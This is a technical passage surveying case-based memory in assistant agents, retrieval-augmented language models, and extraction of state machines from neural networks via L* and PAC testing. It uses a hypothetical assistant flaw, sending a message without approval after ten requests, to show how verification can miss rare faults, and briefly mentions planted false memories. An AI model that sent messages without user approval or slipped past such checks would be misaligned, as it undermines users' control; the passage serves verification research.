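*Giving Personal Assistant Agents a Case-Based Memory* (Chen and Barthès, 2010) describes an assistant called MemoPA that takes requests in casual language and passes tasks on to other programs. Its memory is meant to save it from starting from scratch on a task similar to one it has already done. Chen and Barthès regard turning dialogues and task results into formal situations automatically as a major problem. Maes's programmers fixed the features in advance, but in MemoPA software has to do the sorting that produces the alphabet, and its errors become part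 of the stored cases. The same problem arises when developers attach case memories to language models.

There may also be no short rule to extract. Aamodt and Plaza trace part of the case-based idea to Wittgenstein's observation that concepts such as "chair" or "bird" cannot be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features, so one might represent them by their instances. "Messages this user would want to check first" could well be such a concept. Payne and colleagues' results suggest that whether a short rule exists depends on the behaviour. CN2 needed very few rules for mailboxes that held mailing-list digests, where the sender and subject hardly vary. For other mailboxes, the number of rules kept growing with the number of messages.

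### An example with two features

In this small example, an assistant rates each outgoing message for importance and urgency, from 0 to 1, and either sends it or asks first, copying the action of the single nearest case. The new message has importance 0.6 and urgency 0.5. The table gives its squared distance to each case, first with equal weights and then with the weight on urgency halved.

| Case | Importance, urgency | Action | Equal weights | Urgency halved |
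|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | send | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8 | ask | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4 | ask | 0.17 | 0.165 |

With equal weights, case C is nearest, so the assistant asks, but with half the weight on urgency, case A is nearest, so it sends. Both columns use the same stored cases, and both versions reproduce all three stored decisions, since each case is at distance zero from itself. A complete list of cases therefore does not determine what the assistant will do. In Maes's agents, the overnight calculation can change the weights like this without anyone deciding to change the behaviour.

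The assistant will also send if it stores a fourth case D, with importance 0.7, urgency 0.6 and the action "send", because D's squared distance is only 0.02. Deleting C has the same effect, since A is then the nearest case.

As long as the cases and weights stay fixed, one can work out an exact rule. The points equally far from two cases form a straight line, so each comparison between A and another case gives a linear inequality. With equal weights and cases A, B and C, the assistant sends exactly when

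1.4 × importance − 0.4 × urgency > 0.65

and

1.4 × importance − 1.2 × urgency > 0.17.

This is a successful white-box extraction. It covers every possible message and matches the assistant on all of them. If importance and urgency are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the assistant sends about 35 percent of messages without asking.

Once the assistant retains D, the rule needs a second pair of inequalities, and the share of messages it sends without asking rises to about 51 percent. The assistant used to ask about a message with importance 0.6 and urgency 0.9, but now sends it straight out, although D was only moderately urgent. By approving one message, the user changed how the assistant treats a sixth of all possible messages. Anyone who had certified the first rule would have to certify the new one from scratch.

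The measure of distance also affects which rules a case-based system can represent. If the designer may choose any measure, two cases are enough for any rule that a program can compute. The measure places every message that should be sent closer to the "send" case and all others closer to the "ask" case. The whole rule is then in the measure, and a reader learns almost nothing from the cases. If the measure is ordinary distance and the memory is finite, the boundaries consist of straight pieces, so the system can only approximate a curved boundary. The rule can therefore be divided among cases, measure and adaptation in very different ways.

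If the user follows a fixed rule and the features distinguish only finitely many situations, an assistant that keeps every case and copies the nearest one will eventually have met every situation. From then on it makes no mistakes, but it has learned this by building a lookup table. If it deletes old cases, as Maes's agents do, it can lose what it had learned.

### The missing waiting state

The assistant's only two features, importance and urgency, don't record whether it has already asked the user about a message. Suppose it asks about the message at (0.6, 0.5) and the user says yes. The message's importance and urgency haven't changed, so the nearest case is still C and the assistant asks again.

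Retaining the approval would end the loop. The assistant would store (0.6, 0.5) with the action "send", find that case at distance zero and send the message. But the case would stay in memory until the assistant deleted it, so the assistant would also send the next similar message without asking. The waiting state in the ask-before-sending machine lasts only until the answer arrives, so it doesn't turn permission for one message into permission for later ones.

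The assistant needs another feature, "already asked", which becomes true when it asks and stays true until the user answers. For the simple machine, recording whether the previous input was a request would be enough, because a request always leaves that machine waiting and a yes or no always leaves it idle. But this record fails if the user remarks on the weather before answering, because the previous input is then no longer a request. Remembering the last ten inputs would fail in the same way after ten such remarks.

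A designer who adds the feature "already asked" must also write the program that updates it. That program is a transition function, so the stored cases supply only the output function. The designer has therefore written by hand the half of the state machine that researchers would otherwise have had the most trouble extracting.

One could instead treat the whole memory as the state. Because Maes's agents keep a limited number of cases, a version with finitely many distinguishable situations is technically a finite state machine that changes state each time it stores a case, but it is far too large to be useful. With only 100 distinguishable situations, two actions and room for 50 cases in order of age, there are 200⁵⁰ possible full memories, or about 10¹¹⁵, compared with 130,593 states in the Care-O-bot model.

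### Tracing a decision to its cases

Defenders of case-based systems can reply that nobody needs such a machine, because each decision comes with its own explanation. Maes and Kozierok count it as an advantage of their design that the agent can show the user the earlier situations it relied on and point out the similarities in terms the user already knows. A monolithic network provides nothing comparable. If a case-based assistant sends a letter it should have asked about, the user can find the cases that led to the decision and delete or correct them.

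This is useful after a mistake, but less so for approving a behaviour in advance. In the two-feature example, the explanation for asking would be case C, a low-importance message that the user wanted to be consulted about. It would not show that A was almost as close, or that the assistant would have sent the message if its importance had been 0.61 instead of 0.6.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, object that pointing to neighbours is also impractical when cases have hundreds or thousands of features, since the reader can't tell which ones mattered. In one of their examples, a program that classifies handwritten digits by the nearest stored image correctly identifies a 4, but would classify it as a 9 if 13 of its 784 pixels were changed. Those 13 pixels explain the decision better than a picture of another 4 does.

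They study two kinds of feature-based explanation. A counterfactual is a changed input that gets a different answer, like the altered digit. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever values the other features take. In the example with cases A, B and C, if a message has importance 0.3, importance alone is a sufficient reason for asking, because no urgency between 0 and 1 would make the assistant send. At (0.6, 0.5), neither feature is sufficient on its own.

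A sufficient reason is useful here because it is a small general rule that covers every situation with the listed values, including ones that have never occurred. The shortest such reason is preferable, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard in every setting they consider. No known method is therefore fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

For yes-or-no features and a single nearest neighbour, their proof uses the well-known hard problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. They turn each point into a feature and each line into a negative case that has a 1 for its two endpoints. For each negative case they add two positive ones, each with one of those 1s changed to 0. The input to explain is all zeros, which the program classifies as positive. A set of features is then a sufficient reason exactly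 when it touches every line. A method that always found the shortest reason quickly would therefore solve the hard problem quickly too.

It is often easier to find a minimal reason, meaning one from which no feature can be dropped. A minimal reason need not be the shortest. In one of Barceló and colleagues' examples, features 1 and 2 together form a minimal reason, but feature 3 is sufficient alone. To find a minimal reason, a program starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. The difficulty lies in checking sufficiency:

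| Distance | One nearest case | Fixed vote of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | fast | fast |
| Sum of absolute differences | fast | hard |
| Number of differing yes-or-no features | fast | hard |

Here "fast" means that the time grows as a power of the input size. Ordinary distance is easy to handle because, as with the two-feature rule, the comparisons are linear inequalities, which standard methods can solve. But the power grows with the number of votes. The exact description can have up to n²ᵏ pieces for n cases and k votes, so the limit for 1,000 cases and five votes is 10³⁰. Few real memories would come near that limit, but an exact description that is computable in principle can still be much too long to read.

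Maes's agents use five neighbours and many features without a natural numerical scale, so they resemble the hard settings more than the easy one. But the table does not cover their learned distances and weighted scores, so the theorems do not apply to them directly. Worst-case hardness may also matter little in practice, especially for an agent with only 32 features. For a single nearest neighbour, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations in under two minutes, even for the hard problems, on data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases.

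A greater obstacle is that each reason holds for one situation and one state of the memory. Describing when the assistant asks would require enough reasons to cover all situations, and a new set whenever the assistant retained a case or recalculated its weights. Even then, the reasons would not capture the order of events. They could show that the assistant asks about every message of low importance, but not that it waits for the answer.

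### Cases that are themselves descriptions

The search for similar cases can also happen before the assistant is built. *CABS* (Funk, 1998) does this for telephone services. Telephone networks were too large and complex for a detailed formal specification to be practical, but engineers could write formal "sketches" of what each service does. CABS stores these sketches as a library of cases. Each case contains terms for external stimuli and visible responses, and transition rules that connect them. A state is a set of statements that are true at a given moment.

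A designer who wants a new service draws an example of how it should behave. The program searches the library for services with similar behaviour and proposes one. The designer adapts it, and the program checks the result against the example. This is the case-based cycle of retrieval, reuse, revision and retention, with descriptions of reactive systems as the cases.

A poor match can lead to a wrong action in Maes's design, whereas in CABS it gives the designer an unsuitable draft, which they can reject. The finished service follows its transition rules and no longer depends on the similarity measure. Adding a case to the library does not change existing services.

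CABS lacks the learning that made Maes's agents attractive, since a person has to approve each new service and the library does not adapt to a user's habits. It also checks a service only against the designer's examples. Funk lists a theorem prover and an analysis of interactions between modules as possible extensions, so services that are sound individually could still produce feature interactions.

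A personal assistant could combine the two designs. It would learn from the user's history which stored behaviour suits a message, but each stored behaviour would be a small state machine, such as one that asks the user a question and waits for the answer. If every machine in the library met the requirement about sending, a poor match could lead to an unnecessary question but not to an unapproved message. The assistant would also have to finish running one machine before it retrieved another for the same message. Otherwise it could switch machines before the user had answered, and the new machine would receive a "yes" meant for the previous one.

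## Language models that retrieve stored cases

In Maes's agents, programmers chose the features by which the agent compared situations, such as the sender of a message, whereas a language model computes its own basis for comparison. To predict the next word, it turns the preceding text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts likely to continue in the same way tend to have vectors close together. Researchers first used these vectors to look up stored text and predict single words. Others have since built agents that look up whole past tasks and use them to plan new ones.

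### Mixing a network's prediction with stored contexts

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model. They ran a trained network once over a collection of text and stored an entry for every token (a word or part of a word). Each entry's key is the vector for the text before the token, and its value is the token.

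To predict how a new text x continues, the program computes its vector and finds the nearest stored keys, 1,024 of them in the main experiments. Each gets a weight of exp(−d), where d is its squared distance from the new vector. The probability p_kNN of a token y is the share of the total weight held by entries whose value is y. The program then mixes this with the network's own prediction, p_LM:

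p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x).

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. The best value was 0.25 when the stored text was the network's own training text, and 0.65 when a network trained on Wikipedia predicted the text of books.

In one test passage, about a New Zealand rugby tour, the word after "made a significant impact on the" is "development". The network alone assigned it a probability of 0.124. A stored passage about the team's captain contains "had a lasting impact on the" followed by the same word, so the lookup assigned it 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the mixture assigns it about 0.34.

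The usual measure of such predictions is perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/16 every time has a perplexity of 16. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training, even though the network had already trained on the stored text.

The stored entries are readable, but they explain only part of a prediction. With λ at 0.25, they can change a token's probability by at most 0.25. The network also supplies the distances, which matter a great deal. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the lookup with counts of short word sequences, perplexity fell by only about 0.2, whereas the lookup had lowered it by 1.9 on the same articles.

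### How RetoMaton turns entries into states

The Wikipedia set has 103 million entries, and searching them for every token is slow. Alon, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, reduced the number of searches with a program called RetoMaton, short for "retrieval automaton". If a stored passage resembles the current text and both continue with the same token, the next entry in that passage will probably be useful too. The program exploits this as follows:

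1. It gives each entry a pointer to the entry that comes next in the stored text.
2. It groups entries with similar keys into clusters. The Wikipedia entries form one million clusters of about 100 each, and each cluster is a state.
3. It turns the pointers into transitions. From state q, token w leads to every state that contains the successor of an entry in q with value w.
4. To start predicting, it makes one full search and enters all the states that contain the retrieved entries.
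5. After each new token, it follows the transitions from all its current states and computes the lookup prediction from the entries it finds there. If the number of states falls below a threshold, it searches again and adds the results.

The clusters let the automaton combine passages. Alon and colleagues give the example of a collection with two sentences, "The U.S. president is Joe Biden" and "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joseph Robinette Biden". The entries just before the first names have similar keys and share a state. The automaton can therefore follow "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joe Biden", a sentence that is not in the collection.

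RetoMaton could skip 81 percent of the searches on the Wikipedia set without a loss in perplexity. When it searched at every step, perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08 on that set and from 12.34 to 10.49 on legal texts. Legal language is repetitive. In the legal validation set, 62 percent of five-token sequences also occurred in the training text, compared with 21 percent for Wikipedia.

For Wikipedia, the reduction in searches is a more solid result than the lower perplexity. The perplexity of 16.65 comes from a version of the nearest-neighbour model that uses faster, approximate distances, and Khandelwal and colleagues had already reached 16.12 with exact ones. Pointers alone brought perplexity down to 16.12, so clustering contributed little to the improvement and mainly let the program go longer between searches.

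### What the automaton describes

RetoMaton has states, an alphabet and transitions, and Alon and colleagues relate it to earlier work on extracting automata from neural networks. But its transitions record which passages follow which in a text collection. A state is a group of similar places in that text, and nobody has assigned it a meaning. The researcher chooses the number of states. On Wikipedia, 500,000 states worked about as well as a million, while 100,000 were too coarse.

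The automaton also can't produce the model's output by itself. RetoMaton can have many next states, whereas a Mealy machine has only one, and their weights depend on the network's vector for the whole preceding text. The program then mixes the result with the network's own prediction. Without the network, it could neither compute the weights nor run the searches.

Suppose someone built such an automaton from a message assistant's logs, hoping to find the waiting state of the ask-before-sending machine. The points where the assistant has just asked a question might form one cluster, but they could just as well be split by topic, with dentist appointments in one state and invoices in another.

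Shared pointers could also cause a model checker to report a violation that the assistant might never commit. If one cluster contained a place where the user had said yes and a similar place where the user had not yet answered, the automaton would have a path from an unanswered question to a sent message, even if no log contained such a run. This path would arise in the same way as the sentence about the 46th president.

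### What followed

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that the nearest-neighbour model did well when patterns in the input were enough to determine the answer, but poorly when it had to combine several pieces of information, even if the retrieval was perfect. *Rethinking Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested a successor to RetoMaton. Its automaton, built from Wikipedia, did not improve a LLaMA language model on any of the tasks tested, but the researchers could use its paths to trace which stored passages had contributed to an answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) also uses stored entries to explain outputs, by attributing single output tokens to parts of the text the model was given.

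Storage was another problem. According to *Memory Decoder* (2025), the entries for the Wikipedia set take up nearly 500 GB even with a small network. It trains a second network to imitate the lookup, and the entries are no longer needed after training. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) continues this approach, and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains the memory network on a teacher's saved predictions instead of the stored entries. These designs are more practical, but they put the cases back into weights, so nobody can look up the passage behind a prediction.

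### Memento and its case bank

Readable cases have survived in agents that store whole tasks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, describe an agent that answers research questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. One language model, the planner, divides the task into subtasks, and another, the executor, carries them out. Their weights never change. The agent learns by adding to a "case bank":

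- **Writing.** When a task ends, the agent stores the task s, the plan a and a reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps failures as well as successes.
- **Reading.** In the simpler version, the agent converts the new task into a vector and retrieves the K cases whose tasks are most similar. It adds them to the planner's prompt, and the planner writes a new plan.
- **Scoring.** In the other version, a small network computes a score Q(s, c), an estimate of the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it retrieves case c. The network learns from earlier retrievals and their outcomes, with the loss −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q). The agent then retrieves the K cases with the highest scores.

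Zhou and colleagues express the whole policy as

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) p_LLM(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over all cases c in the memory M. Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p_LLM is the probability that the language model writes plan a after reading task s and case c. The formula resembles Khandelwal and colleagues' mixture, but there the stored entries produced a prediction by simple arithmetic. In Memento, a case affects the plan only through the language model, which may copy it, adapt it or disregard it. The formula is also a simplification, because the planner usually reads several cases together and their effects need not add up.

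Memento's headline result is 87.88 percent on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools and many steps, with three attempts allowed at each question. With one attempt, the same pair of models scored 70.91 percent. The agent also built up its memory over three passes through these questions, so it may have retrieved its own earlier attempts at them. Its score of 79.40 percent on GAIA's separate test questions, where it used only cases from the validation set, is better evidence that cases carry over to new tasks. The 87.88 and 79.40 percent scores were both near the top of the public ranking in June 2025.

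It is less clear how much of this comes from the cases. On a collection of seven question-answering sets, adding case memory raised a partial-match score from 72.2 to 80.4 percent. Zhou and colleagues also ran the agent through that collection five times. Accuracy rose from 80.46 to 85.44 percent with case memory and learned scoring, and from 78.65 to 84.47 percent without case memory. Case memory never added more than two points in these runs, and accuracy improved no more from pass to pass with it than without it. The gains were larger, between 4.7 and 9.6 points, on three question sets that differed from those in memory.

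### A changing memory read by a network

Memento has both of the difficulties described so far. Its memory changes with use, as in Maes's agents, where one new case could alter many decisions, and a monolithic network determines what each retrieved case leads to. Its successor, *Memento-Skills* (2026), defines the agent's state as the current situation together with its entire memory, which makes the first difficulty explicit. There, the agent can also rewrite the instructions and program code inside a stored skill, so old entries may change too.

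Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how such changes affect three agents. One writes code to query health records, one plans a car's path and one detects network attacks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error and may then store it again. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

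| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| What a language model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| What passes a check against the correct answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| The same, with rarely used and unhelpful cases deleted | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

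The second difficulty is harder to see from outside, because a case can be in the prompt without having any effect. *EvoMemState* (2026) reports that personal agents answered only 50.5 percent of questions correctly on average when they had all the relevant memories, and 48.9 percent when they were also given a fixed prompt to reconsider those memories first.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on what they retrieve. They distinguished raw experience, the full record of a past task, from condensed experience, a summary or lesson drawn from such records. They then deleted the content, shuffled the steps or substituted material from unrelated tasks. These changes usually made the agents much less successful when applied to raw records, but mostly made little difference when applied to summaries.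 One agent that had only summaries did worse when they were removed, but about as well as before when they were replaced with meaningless characters.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated, layer by layer, how much each part of the prompt contributed to one network's output. Summaries contributed little in any layer, raw records contributed moderately, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers. On questions that the model could answer from its training, neither summaries nor raw records mattered much.

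These results suggest that a lesson stored in an assistant's memory, such as "always ask before sending", might have little influence on what the assistant does, even though it reads like a description of its behaviour. A full record of an occasion when the assistant asked could have more influence. But the interventions mainly measured success at tasks. An assistant that stopped asking could still send the right message and count as successful, so whether it asks would have to be measured separately.

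### Freezing the memory and logging retrievals

A developer can remove the first difficulty by freezing the case bank and, in Memento, the scoring network. With M fixed, the policy formula gives each plan a fixed probability in each situation, so an extracted description stays current as long as the language models don't change either. Memento's run on the GAIA test questions shows that an agent can work with cases it collected earlier.

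An agent with a frozen memory stops learning. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a frozen memory did better than one that stored everything, but worse than one that added only cases checked against the correct answer. A developer could compromise by adding checked cases in batches and repeating the extraction after each batch. The bottom row of the table is encouraging, since a few hundred cases are few enough for a person to read. But a mail assistant has no answer key for its decisions, and when a language model judged the cases instead, the driving agent did worse than with a frozen memory.

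A log of retrievals would help define the alphabet. A frozen bank has finitely many cases, so the log consists of ready-made symbols. The health-records agent retrieves four cases at a time, and 248 cases allow about 154 million such sets, although most would probably never occur. However, the retrieved set doesn't determine the output. Two requests, "send this to Anna" and "send this to Anna once she confirms", might retrieve the same four cases, and the assistant might ask about only one of the requests. The log groups situations by the cases retrieved, but the network's behaviour within each group still needs a description.

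Freezing the memory also does not make a network use what it retrieves. One of the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had a fixed memory, and it showed the same pattern as those whose memories grew. A researcher can therefore tell from a log entry only that a case was in the prompt. To find out whether the case affected the output, the researcher has to run the same situation with the case removed or replaced. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) builds this kind of test into the agent, which keeps only memories that reliably improve its answer. In the reported tests, the agent gave better answers than it did with selection by similarity, and it adopted none of the planted false memories.

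Frozen memory makes such comparisons cleaner because nothing else changes between runs. A researcher could give the assistant the same hundred messages with and without the stored episodes in which it asked first, and count how often it asks in each case. The difference would measure the effect of those episodes on that behaviour. If the assistant still asked in most of the runs without them, the behaviour would have to come from the rest of the prompt and the network's weights, not the case bank.

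## Neural networks questioned until they yield an automaton

If a behaviour comes from a network's weights, there are no stored episodes to remove or replace. A researcher can still enter sequences of inputs, record the outputs and build a state machine that reproduces them. The best-known method for choosing the sequences is the L* algorithm. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that two kinds of question are enough to identify an unknown automaton exactly, but a trained network can answer only one of the two kinds.

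### Membership and equivalence queries

Angluin designed L* for deterministic finite automata (DFAs), state machines whose only output is "accept" or "reject". Researchers in this field call a sequence of input symbols a word, and the set of words that an automaton accepts its language. The learner knows the alphabet and can ask two kinds of question about the hidden automaton:

- **Membership query.** Does the automaton accept this word?
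- **Equivalence query.** Is this proposed automaton correct? If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, which is a word on which the two automata disagree.

A Mealy machine has more than two outputs, so the first question becomes what the last output is for a given word. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) credits this version of L* to Niese.

Answering a membership query takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are much harder, because runs alone can't answer them without a bound on the number of states. Extraction methods therefore differ mainly in how they replace equivalence queries.

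In L*, two histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. L* can't try every continuation, so it starts with short ones and adds longer ones as needed. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that learning algorithms typically depend on this link between states and continuations, which makes them hard to extend to automata over infinite runs, the main model for reasoning about reactive systems. Mealy machines have the link, so this difficulty does not arise for the message assistant.

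### Running L* on the message assistant

Suppose a network follows the ask-before-sending rule and a researcher wants to recover the rule as an automaton. The L* algorithm keeps a table in which each row stands for a sequence of inputs so far and each column for a continuation. Each cell holds the network's last output after it receives the row's inputs followed by the column's.

1. L* starts with one row, for no input at all, and one column for each input symbol. The outputs are ask, nothing and nothing.
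2. It adds a row for each one-symbol extension. The rows for "yes" and "no" match the first row, but the row for "request" doesn't.
3. A new pattern means a new state, so L* extends "request" by one symbol in each possible way.
4. These three rows all match patterns that the table already contains, so L* can stop and propose a machine.

| Inputs so far | request | yes | no | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
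| none | ask | nothing | nothing | idle |
| request | nothing | send | drop | waiting |
| yes | ask | nothing | nothing | idle |
| no | ask | nothing | nothing | idle |
| request, request | nothing | send | drop | waiting |
| request, yes | ask | nothing | nothing | idle |
| request, no | ask | nothing | nothing | idle |

The two patterns are the two states. The first two rows give their outputs, and the other rows show where each input leads. L* has recovered the whole machine from 21 membership queries, none longer than three symbols, without being given the number of states in advance.

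### A fault that short words do not reveal

Suppose the network has one flaw. When it receives ten requests in a row, it sends the message on the tenth without approval and then behaves as if idle. L* still fills in the same table, because no word in the table is long enough to reveal the flaw. The extracted machine therefore passes the check that an approval precedes every send, although the network fails it.

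Only one of the 59,049 words of length ten exposes the flaw, so a tester using brute force has to run all of them to be sure of finding it. A tester who picks ten-symbol words at random needs about 41,000 of them for an even chance of finding the flaw.

If someone supplies that word as a counterexample, L* quickly completes the automaton. It first adds a row for each number of requests from one to ten. The rows for eight and nine requests differ, because one more request produces "send" after nine but nothing after eight. The rows for seven and eight look identical, but one more request leads from them to rows that differ, so they can't be the same state. L* separates them by adding the column "request, request". It then separates six requests from seven in the same way, and so on down to one and two.

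The resulting machine has ten states, one idle and nine waiting, and the waiting states differ only in how many requests have arrived. In the last waiting state, a request produces "send", a violation that a checker would find immediately. The finished table has 340 cells, some of which repeat the same word, so L* needs far fewer trials than brute force.

The number of membership queries generally grows modestly. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound for L* as O(|Σ|n²m), where |Σ| is the number of input symbols, n the number of states and m the length of the longest counterexample. For the flawed assistant, |Σ|n²m is 3,000. A later algorithm, TTT, has a smaller bound of O(|Σ|n² + n log m). Both bounds assume somebody answers the equivalence queries.

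### Looking for counterexamples inside the network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) combines L* with a search that uses the network's internal values. A recurrent neural network reads a word one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. The final vector determines whether the network accepts the word. The network is much like a state machine, except that its vector can take an enormous number of values.

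Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, summarise how the method replaces the equivalence query. In outline:

1. L* proposes an automaton on the basis of membership queries to the network.
2. A second program divides the space of state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state. This gives another automaton, a rough one based on the network's internal values.
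3. The program compares the two, which is easy because both are finite.
4. If they disagree on a word, a run of the network settles which is wrong. If L*'s proposal is wrong, the word is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program divides the regions more finely.
5. The process ends when the two automata agree.

This is white-box extraction, although the membership queries need only inputs and outputs. The program divides a region of the vector space only when a disagreement makes it necessary, because dividing the space very finely from the start would produce far too many states. Weiss and colleagues report that the method is efficient and extracts accurate automata even from networks with large state vectors in which small differences matter.

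The method can also find errors in the network. In an extended version of the work, Weiss and colleagues (2024) report words that seemingly "perfect" networks misclassify because they had not learned the intended generalisation. A test set may easily contain no such word, but the search is more likely to find one because it looks for words that the network and a simple automaton classify differently. If that automaton is the intended rule, as with the message assistant's two-state machine, every counterexample is a fault in the network.

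However, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. Suppose the first division puts the vectors for one to nine requests into a single region. The rough automaton then has the same two states as L*'s proposal, so the process ends without testing ten requests. The vectors may differ slightly after each request, but the program examines those differences only if the two automata disagree.

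### What random tests can guarantee

A tester without access to internal values can replace the equivalence query with random words, and can attach a guarantee to the result. The standard form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a criterion due to Valiant, which Angluin (1987), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compared with equivalence queries. The tester chooses ε, the largest share of wrong answers to tolerate, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of being misled. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use this number of random tests for the i-th equivalence query:

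n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

If a proposed automaton is wrong on more than a share ε of the words, the chance that it is right on all of n random words is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The i-th equivalence query uses n(i) words, which brings this bound down to δ/2ⁱ. These chances add up to at most δ over any number of equivalence queries. With ε and δ both set to 0.005, the first query needs 1,199 words.

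This guarantee is of little use for the flawed assistant. The two-state machine misclassifies only one of the 59,049 words of length ten. That error rate is far below an ε of 0.005, so the machine satisfies the guarantee even though the network can send without approval. Under the formula, finding that word with 95 percent confidence requires about 218,000 random words, nearly four times as many as there are words of that length.

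The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the tester draws words from. If the words come from real conversations, ε limits how often the description will be wrong in similar conversations. But an unneeded question and an unapproved send count as equal errors, and the guarantee gives no protection against a user who deliberately looks for cases where the description is wrong.

Da Silva and Yovine show how much the tester's choice of words can matter. They studied a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets. No finite automaton can handle brackets nested to unlimited depth, so they extracted a tree automaton, which works on the nested structure of a word. An earlier method did the same for recurrent networks, but it needed the networks' internal values and labelled every unbalanced string "reject" without running the network on it.

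When da Silva and Yovine followed that practice, they obtained a two-state automaton and the correct grammar for balanced brackets after 136 membership queries. When they ran the transformer on unbalanced strings too, the automaton grew to 53 states. The transformer had accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings in the run (79 percent), some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones, so the two-state automaton was accurate only for balanced strings. The learning program chose the strings, so the 79 percent doesn't estimate how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general. On 15 other languages, whose definitions exclude every unbalanced string, the new method found no accepted unbalanced strings in 24,228 attempts, so the method itself does not seem to produce these acceptances.

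A tester of the message assistant could make a similar mistake by never entering "yes" when no question is open, since that input seems pointless. This case is one of the six cells in the machine's table, and an assistant that responds by sending a message violates the requirement.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The method of Weiss and colleagues needs a state vector that changes with each symbol. A transformer that classifies strings has no such vector, because it processes all the symbols of a string at once. Zhang and colleagues first trained a small transformer to decide whether strings belong to a given language. To get such a vector, they then trained a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to end with a similar internal vector. They applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. This is also white-box extraction because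 it uses the transformer's internal vectors, although Zhang and colleagues call the transformer a black box.

Their main measure is the share of test strings on which two classifiers agree. About half of the strings in each set belonged to the language, so a classifier that always gives the same answer agrees with the language about 50 percent of the time. The table shows the percentages of agreement for six of their 16 languages.

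| Language | Transformer and language | Recurrent network and transformer | Automaton and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No three zeros in a row | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 92.2 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s | 53.1 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Parity | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |

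When the transformer had learned the language perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every test string. Transformers that had not learned the language perfectly could yield large automata. Those for divisibility by 3 and for the language about odd runs had around 30 states, although fewer than ten are enough to recognise either language. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as evidence that transformers memorise particular sequences when they fail to find the rule.

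That may be right, but the automaton for divisibility by 3 disagrees with the transformer on almost a third of the strings, so it is weak evidence of how the transformer works. Some of its 30 states could come from the recurrent network used as a stand-in. When Zhang and colleagues used another type of recurrent network, agreement on the language about odd runs fell from 97 to 93 percent.

The parity result is odd because the stand-in agreed with the transformer only half the time, yet the automaton extracted from that stand-in agreed almost perfectly. If the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, a one-state automaton could match it. That would explain the high agreement in the last column, but not the stand-in's failure. Since a high agreement rate can simply mean that the network did something trivial, anyone claiming faithfulness should also report how varied the network's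 responses were.

### Larger alphabets, rewriting and unreliable answers

The alphabets so far have had two or three symbols, but a real assistant also receives quantities, such as an amount of money or a time of day, and no table can have a column for every number. Irie and colleagues use symbolic Mealy machines to handle such inputs. In these machines, a transition can carry a condition such as "100 or more". Their algorithm keeps a small set of representative inputs, generalises from them to intervals or other conditions, and adds a representative when a counterexample shows that one is needed. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm terminates and the number of equivalence queries grows at most in proportion to the number of states.

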